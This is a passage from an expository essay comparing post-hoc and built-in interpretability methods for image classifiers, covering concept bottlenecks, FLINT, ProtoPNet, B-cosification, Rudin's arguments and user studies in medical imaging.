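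Even without a residual, the concepts can be wrong. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with the same number of random ones and got similar accuracy. The same can happen in the two-map network with the meaningless concepts A1 + A2 and A1 − A2. For the "bird" photograph, their values are 1.5 and 0.5, and a head with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 computes 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, the original logit. This head gives the original logit for every other image too, because A1 and A2 can be recovered from the two values.

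Schmalwasser and colleagues then used artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose true concepts they knew. They trained the concept vectors on pictures that showed the same concepts in a very different style. The learned head still classified every object correctly. When they replaced it with a head that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%. The learned head had evidently adapted to concept values that did not measure the concepts they were named after.

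Random mistakes in the concept labels did much less harm. With a quarter of the labels wrong at random, the correct rule still reached 98% accuracy, because such errors average out in training. Errors do not average out when they are consistent, for example when a labelling model marks a boat wherever there is water. With labels from one such model, the correct rule's accuracy was only 4%, barely better than guessing among 36 classes.

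All these models compute their predictions through units named after concepts, so they pass the strictest test for ad-hoc methods. However, a unit that passes this test may not represent the concept it is named after.

### One framework, three positions

FLINT, from Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, can fall on either side depending on how someone uses it. It has two parts. A predictor *f* classifies the image as usual. An interpreter *g* reads some of the predictor's hidden layers, turns them into a few dozen attributes and computes its own class scores from a weighted sum of these. The training loss is

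$$L = L_{\text{pred}}(f) + L_{\text{int}}(f, g).$$

The second term rewards *g* for agreeing with *f*, for using few attributes per image, and for keeping enough information to reconstruct the image.

Parekh and colleagues normally train FLINT's predictor, *f*, and interpreter, *g*, together, which makes FLINT ad-hoc by timing and by its effect on the network. If a trained classifier already exists, they freeze it and train only *g*, which makes FLINT post-hoc. In both cases the prediction comes from *f*, so altering the interpreter's attributes would not change it. With joint training, *f* and *g* assigned the same class to 91% to 99% of images, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 they disagreed on about 7% of images, and for those the interpreter explains a class that the predictor did not assign.

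Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that complete faithfulness is not guaranteed, because the two parts differ in their last layers. They suggest that users who prioritize faithfulness could use *g* to make the decisions. The attributes would then determine the prediction, and *f* would only supply the hidden layers.

### Misplaced methods in Fan and colleagues' scheme

Fan and colleagues misplace at least two methods under post-hoc interpretation that fit their own definitions of ad-hoc classes. They list ProtoPNet under explaining by case, although it has an inserted layer with a special function, a feature they include in the ad-hoc class "model renovation". The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues appears under saliency, but it acts during training and is an extra loss term that serves interpretability, which is how they define the ad-hoc class "interpretable representation".

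Some methods probably fall on both sides because the scheme sorts each side by a different criterion. Several post-hoc classes are kinds of explanation, such as saliency maps, cases and text, while the ad-hoc classes are ways of changing a network. A method that changes the network and also produces one of these explanations therefore fits both. Fan and colleagues allow such overlaps, but adding a penalty during training is not a way of explaining an existing model.

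Calling the penalty post-hoc is at least defensible by the strictest criterion, which is not true of ProtoPNet.

### The cases against the criteria

| Case | When applied | Do predictions change? | Does the prediction run through the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, or head weights read as prototypes | After training | No | The scores average to the logit, but the network does not compute them separately |
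| TTE-CAM | After training | No | Yes |
| SoftCAM with a penalty | During training | Yes | Yes |
| KMEx | After training | Yes, some | Yes |
| B-cosification | After training, followed by more training | Yes | Yes |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | After training | Yes | Yes |
| The same with a residual | After training | Yes | Partly |
| FLINT, trained jointly | During training | Yes | No |
| FLINT, predictor frozen | After training | No | No |
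| FLINT, interpreter decides | During or after training | Yes | Yes |
| ProtoPNet | During training | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient penalty | During training | Yes | No |

Whether a method changes the network's predictions matters most when someone has to explain a decision the network has already made. If a hospital's CNN missed a tumour last month, a B-cosified copy might not make the same mistake, and its explanation would describe a different network. CAM, TTE-CAM and FLINT with a frozen predictor all preserve the original decision, though FLINT's interpreter may output a different one. Changed predictions also matter to a manufacturer that has already tested its network, because it would have to repeat the tests.

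For someone choosing a network for future decisions, whether the network uses the explanation to compute its prediction matters more than whether the method is applied during or after training. Timing makes almost no difference here, since KMEx, a converted B-cos network and a ProtoPNet all explain their own predictions. This criterion also depends on which model's output people act on, as KMEx and FLINT show, so one cannot always apply it to a method in isolation.

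Timing mainly helps estimate how much work a method requires. It indicates whether one can reuse existing weights, but not how much work remains. TTE-CAM only has to copy the head's weights, while B-cosification can take another 90 passes through ImageNet.

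## The arguments over which side to prefer

The best-known argument for building readable models comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains.
- An interpretable model can usually match the accuracy of a black box.
- People who make high-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

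Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Most of Rudin's examples are from criminal justice, medicine and lending, where the data are often tables. For images, the main evidence is ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to design.

The conclusion also depends on effort, because an interpretable model can take more computing and expert time to build. Rudin answers that the extra effort is worth it to avoid a flawed model when someone's health or freedom is at stake.

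### Does a post-hoc explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Fan and colleagues agree that a 100% accurate interpretation "becomes the original model", and add that users often don't know where an interpretation departs from the model. Rudin concludes that if an explanation agrees with a black box 90% of the time, and so is wrong 10% of the time, one can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

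In this argument, an explanation is a second model that approximates the first, which describes LIME and distilled decision trees well. Rudin considers it a more important problem that even a proxy with almost the same outputs as the black box may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a formula that never uses race could produce the same pattern.

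The 10% disagreement is less serious in itself, because anyone with access to both models can run them on the case at hand and discard the explanation if the answers differ. But this comparison can't show whether two models that give the same answer do so for the same reasons.

Class activation mapping (CAM) is a counterexample to the premise as Rudin states it, because it is completely accurate about one part of the network's calculation but could not replace the network. Boubekki and Clemmensen prove that the map averages to exactly the logit in any CNN with average pooling and a linear head, yet computing the map requires all the convolutional layers.

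Rudin could reply that CAM is exact only because the head it relies on, global average pooling followed by a linear layer, is already interpretable. That seems right, but it implies that even an ordinary ResNet-50 has an interpretable part, which a post-hoc method can describe without error.

CAM doesn't explain why the feature maps have the values they do. Rudin makes the related complaint that saliency maps show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem. ProtoPNet partly answers the complaint by showing which stored patch a region resembles, but it doesn't explain why its convolutional layers represent the two similarly.

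Explanations on both sides are therefore incomplete. However, the explanation from a ProtoPNet or a B-cos network shows part of the computation that produced the output. Most post-hoc methods don't guarantee this, and some popular saliency methods fail even simple randomisation tests. A weaker premise still holds, which is that most post-hoc explanations could be wrong about the network, and a user usually can't tell when they are.

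*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that human experts have the same weakness. A doctor's account of a diagnosis can also suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but it still has value. The paper therefore recommends refining post-hoc methods and validating them systematically. This is a good reason not to abandon imperfect explanations, but it does not justify preferring them when an equally accurate network with a built-in explanation is available.

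### Are readable networks less accurate?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The evidence is good for tabular data. Three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict new arrests in one Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, which can require more than 130 inputs. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance significantly.

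Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, extend the claim to image recognition. They describe an interpretable model as a solution to

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{Penalty}(f),$$

possibly with further constraints on *f*. Here $z_i$ is a training example, and *C* sets how much readability counts. On the training images, a constraint can never reduce the lowest achievable loss, because a search without the constraint covers the same models and more. On new images, the constrained model may still do better if the constraint rules out models that rely on accidents of the training data. Only experiments can settle which effect is larger.

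Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and compared it with an ordinary ResNet-50. Their training penalty keeps the BagNet's evidence maps sparse. The table lists their result with those of Arya and colleagues for B-cosification, Chen and colleagues for the original ProtoPNet, Boubekki and Clemmensen for a retrained ProtoPNet and for KMEx, and Espinosa Zarlenga for a concept bottleneck.

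| Readable network | Data and convolutional layers | Accuracy | Accuracy of counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cosified, older starting weights | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| B-cosified, newer starting weights | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| ProtoPNet, original report | CUB-200 cropped to the bird, VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| ProtoPNet, original report | CUB-200 cropped to the bird, ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
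| ProtoPNet, retrained in 2026 | CUB-200, ResNet-34 | 66.4% | 79.1% |
| KMEx | CUB-200, ResNet-34 | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| Sparse BagNet | Retinal photographs, modified ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | CUB-200 with 22 concepts | 47.6% | 73.3%, with 500 unlabelled units added |

The two B-cosified networks show that the measured effect of conversion on accuracy depends heavily on the counterpart. Conversion lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points compared with the newer ResNet-50 weights, which come from longer training with more variation in the images, but raised it by 0.4 points compared with the older ones. The gain may come partly from the extra training during conversion, up to 90 more passes through ImageNet, which the older network did not receive.

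With ResNet-34 as its base, ProtoPNet trailed the ordinary network by 3.1 points in the original report and by 12.7 in the later one. Cropping explains some of the difference in ProtoPNet's own accuracy between the two reports. Chen and colleagues trained three single ProtoPNets on full photographs, and these scored 4 to 6 points lower than the same designs trained on cropped ones. But cropping presumably helps ordinary networks too, so it doesn't explain why the gap widened.

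The training procedure is a more likely cause. On STL10, a set of everyday photographs, the ProtoPNet trained by Boubekki and Clemmensen classified only 74.2% of even its own training images correctly, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary CNN. Rudin acknowledges that prototype networks are harder to train and that researchers have not yet developed the training tricks available for ordinary networks. The inventors of a design probably know best how to train it, so a hospital new to ProtoPNet may get worse results than the original report suggests.

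Chen and colleagues also raised accuracy on cropped birds to 84.8% by adding the logits of three ProtoPNets. The combined model is as accurate as some of the best ordinary networks, but its explanations use 6,000 prototypes instead of 2,000.

KMEx loses only half a point of accuracy because it leaves the convolutional layers unchanged and replaces only the head. Boubekki and Clemmensen also tried to explain more of the network by comparing prototypes with patches instead of whole images. With patches from the last block of layers, accuracy was 75.2%. Adding patches from the two blocks before it gave more detailed maps but reduced accuracy to 52.8%.

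How BagNet compares with ResNet-50 depends on the measure. Their accuracy differs by less than a percentage point, but the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.904 for BagNet and 0.935 for ResNet-50, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Across ten other sets of retinal photographs, each network was more accurate on five. Djoumessi and colleagues point out that the task suits BagNet because early retinopathy causes only small, local lesions.

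The counterpart of the concept bottleneck also predicts concepts, so it is not an ordinary network, but it shows how much a short list of concepts can reduce accuracy.

Rudin is therefore right that readable networks need not lose accuracy. For images, though, the loss ranges from zero to more than ten points, so the general claim that they "match" ordinary networks is too optimistic. Outside image recognition, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) found a small drop in performance that did not grow with more computing power.

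For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin considers a rule that would forbid deploying a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to apply because it doesn't require a regulator to decide whether two models perform equally well. A regulator comparing the retinopathy networks by accuracy might call them equal and ban the ResNet-50, while one comparing them by AUC would not.

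### Many models with the same accuracy

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate, interpretable models in many fields. The Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, is the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose loss is within some small amount ε of the best:

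$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\},$$

where $f^*$ is the best model and $L$ the loss. If this set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes some simple models, and so some that are both accurate and interpretable.

The argument makes it likely that such models exist but does not prove it for any given task, and they may be hard to find. There is especially little evidence for image recognition. Donnelly and colleagues describe their method for editing ProtoPNets as the first to approximate a Rashomon set in computer vision, and it varies only the network's head. Earlier methods covered decision trees and other small models for binary classification of tabular data.

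The same effect weakens the case for explaining an existing network. In the earlier example of wolves and snow, one model computed *w* + *s* and the other 2*w*, where *w* was a feature of the wolf's face and *s* the amount of snow. They gave identical outputs on the training photographs, so both belong to the Rashomon set even if ε is zero. A perfect explanation of the first model would show that it uses snow, but it is better to switch to the second.

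Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals. If two networks each misdiagnose 5% of X-rays but make their mistakes on different patients, they disagree about 10% of patients. A patient can't learn from a faithful explanation of one network's answer that an equally good network would have given the opposite answer. This is true of readable networks too, since a ProtoPNet is just one member of its Rashomon set. But when the networks are readable, an expert can compare several members and choose one that reasons acceptably.

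### The case for explaining existing networks

The argument for post-hoc methods can take the same form as Rudin's:

- A post-hoc method leaves the network's predictions, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged.
- It works on networks that people already use.
- It usually costs much less than building and testing a new network.
- Some methods need only the network's outputs, so outsiders can apply them.
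- It therefore makes sense to explain existing networks instead of replacing them all.

The first premise is true of the network but not necessarily of the decisions people make with it. A misleading heatmap can persuade a doctor to accept a wrong prediction they would otherwise have questioned. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), a reply to Rudin and other critics, acknowledges concerning results from a variety of experiments on people working with AI. It also reports that post-hoc explanations can be biased, which makes bias in the underlying model harder to detect.

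The point about existing networks is the strongest of the five. If a network has already made a decision, only an explanation of that network can account for that decision. But someone choosing a network for future decisions doesn't have to keep the old one, and the Rashomon effect gives them a reason to look for alternatives.

Post-hoc methods also require less training, though this advantage has shrunk. Grad-CAM needs no additional training, while a new prototype network needs several stages of it. Converting a trained network, as in B-cosification, falls between the two. However, a post-hoc explanation has to be validated, and Rudin points out that a faulty black box with a faulty explanation leaves the user with two models to troubleshoot.

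Outsiders can run LIME or occlusion without the owner's help if they can submit images to the model. They still have to avoid ProPublica's mistake of treating the proxy as if it were the model, which they can do by changing one input at a time and observing the model's own output.

Rudin and Fan both note that companies also have a commercial reason to favour black boxes, because they profit from models that competitors can't easily copy. But secrecy and complexity are separate problems, since a company could keep the weights of a ProtoPNet secret or publish those of a ResNet-50 that nobody can understand.

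In practice, most researchers choose post-hoc methods. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis et al., 2026) reviewed 371 studies and found that 82.2% used post-hoc methods, 5.7% used intrinsically interpretable ones and 12.1% used hybrid approaches. This popularity is weak evidence of quality, because only 193 of the studies validated their explanations, and just ten of those relied on quantitative metrics.

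### What people gain from explanations

Whether explanations help people is a separate question from whether they are faithful. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested both kinds of method on the same tasks with 950 crowd workers, 50 in each of 19 studies. In the agreement task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible labels and picked the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the label names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

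These are the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct label picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (post-hoc) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (ad-hoc) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (ad-hoc) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
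| ProtoTree (ad-hoc) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. BagNet and ProtoPNet helped them most in telling right predictions from wrong ones, with gaps of 18 and 20 points, compared with 5 for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree. Grad-CAM was clearly best in the distinction task, so its maps for different labels can't always look as alike as those in Rudin's husky and flute example. But when the network had misclassified the photograph, participants picked the correct label only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

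BagNet also shows that people can fail to understand a faithful explanation. BagNet predicts the label whose map contains the most evidence, so in principle anyone can read the prediction off the four maps. When Kim and colleagues asked participants to do this for correctly classified birds, they succeeded only 50.4% of the time. The prototype networks had a similar problem. ProtoTree's similarity scores had a correlation of just 0.06 with people's ratings.

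*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE treats prototype networks unfairly. HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, hides the similarity scores and separates the prototypes by class, although many of these networks don't decide that way. It also shows only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's path of up to ten. These objections to the comparison between methods are reasonable. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full tree overwhelmed participants in pilot studies, which is evidence against the full version as an aid for laypeople.

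Participants nevertheless valued explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9% for a high-risk one. The B-cosified ResNet-50 loses 3.6 points, which is within both margins, but the retrained ProtoPNet loses 12.7, which exceeds both. Since the same participants often failed to spot wrong predictions, their preference doesn't show that explanations would improve their decisions.

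Explanations seem more useful for finding spurious cues, features that predict the label only by accident. In the LIME experiment with wolves and huskies, many more students noticed the role of snow after seeing the explanations. Rudin describes a real case in which Zech and colleagues found that their chest X-ray network was using the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine. Rudin thinks an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would always have exposed this.

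That is plausible for a word or a patch of snow, because each occupies a region that a map or a prototype can highlight, but it is too optimistic for cues spread across the whole image. ProtoPNets relied on traces of JPEG compression while their explanations showed matching bird parts. Arya and colleagues cite a 2022 warning by Adebayo and others that post-hoc explanations may also be ineffective when nobody knows which cue to look for. Whether an explanation reveals a cue may therefore depend more on the kind of cue than on whether the method is post-hoc or ad-hoc.

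Djoumessi and colleagues tested their sparse BagNet with six ophthalmologists, who looked for diabetic retinopathy in 60 retinal photographs per task. The ophthalmologists worked first without AI, then with the network's prediction and confidence, and finally with boxes around the regions that contributed most to a prediction of disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right on exactly 75% of them.

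| Support | Accuracy | Accuracy on mild disease | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 seconds |
| Prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 seconds |
| Prediction, confidence and boxes | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 seconds |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The boxes added 2.8 points overall and 11.6 points for mild disease, but neither difference was statistically significant. The clearest benefit of the explanations was that they reduced the time per image by about a quarter. The researchers found no significant effect on accuracy when the network was wrong, though this was the case for only 15 photographs per task. Three of the six ophthalmologists also co-wrote the paper.

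The study doesn't show that an ad-hoc explanation works better than a post-hoc one, because the doctors never saw a heatmap from the ordinary ResNet-50. Djoumessi and colleagues compared the two without testing doctors, by checking each against lesions that ophthalmologists had marked. About 94% of BagNet's boxes contained a lesion, compared with 66% of the boxes from guided backpropagation on the ResNet-50. Boxes that miss lesions would probably waste a doctor's time. However, this test measures agreement with doctors, and a box without a lesion could still correctly show that the ResNet-50 uses something else.

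### Which side for which purpose

Post-hoc methods are the natural starting point for debugging an existing network. They take little effort to apply, and they examine the network the developer wants to fix, whereas an ad-hoc design would replace it. A highlighted region only suggests a cause, so the developer should cover or alter it and check the output. An ad-hoc design becomes more attractive once the fault is known, because a user can delete a bad prototype or correct a concept directly.

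A hospital choosing a new system has more reason to prefer an ad-hoc network, especially for a disease with small, local signs. The network should first perform as well as an ordinary one on the hospital's own patients, by a measure that reflects the harm of missed cases. According to Fotopoulos and colleagues, the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems, including AI for cancer diagnosis, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Rudin and colleagues accept that some medical tasks, such as outlining the chambers of the heart, don't need interpretability because a doctor can check and correct the result.

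The choice is less clear for scientific discovery. A concept bottleneck can't reveal a sign of disease that is missing from its list of concepts, so a researcher looking for new patterns needs prototypes learned from data or post-hoc analysis of an unrestricted network. Rudin argues that a transparent model might find the same patterns if its designer makes it flexible enough. In either case, a pattern in one network may be an arbitrary choice among several that fit the data (the Rashomon effect). A researcher can look for the pattern in other accurate networks and then test it on new data or in the laboratory.

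For an outside audit, the auditor's access matters more than the network's design. If the owner allows only queries, the auditor has to use post-hoc methods that rely only on outputs, and a ProtoPNet is as opaque as a ResNet-50. If the owner hands over the weights, an ad-hoc network lets the auditor examine the prototypes or concepts behind a decision and change them to see whether the decision changes. The auditor would still need post-hoc methods to examine the layers beneath them.
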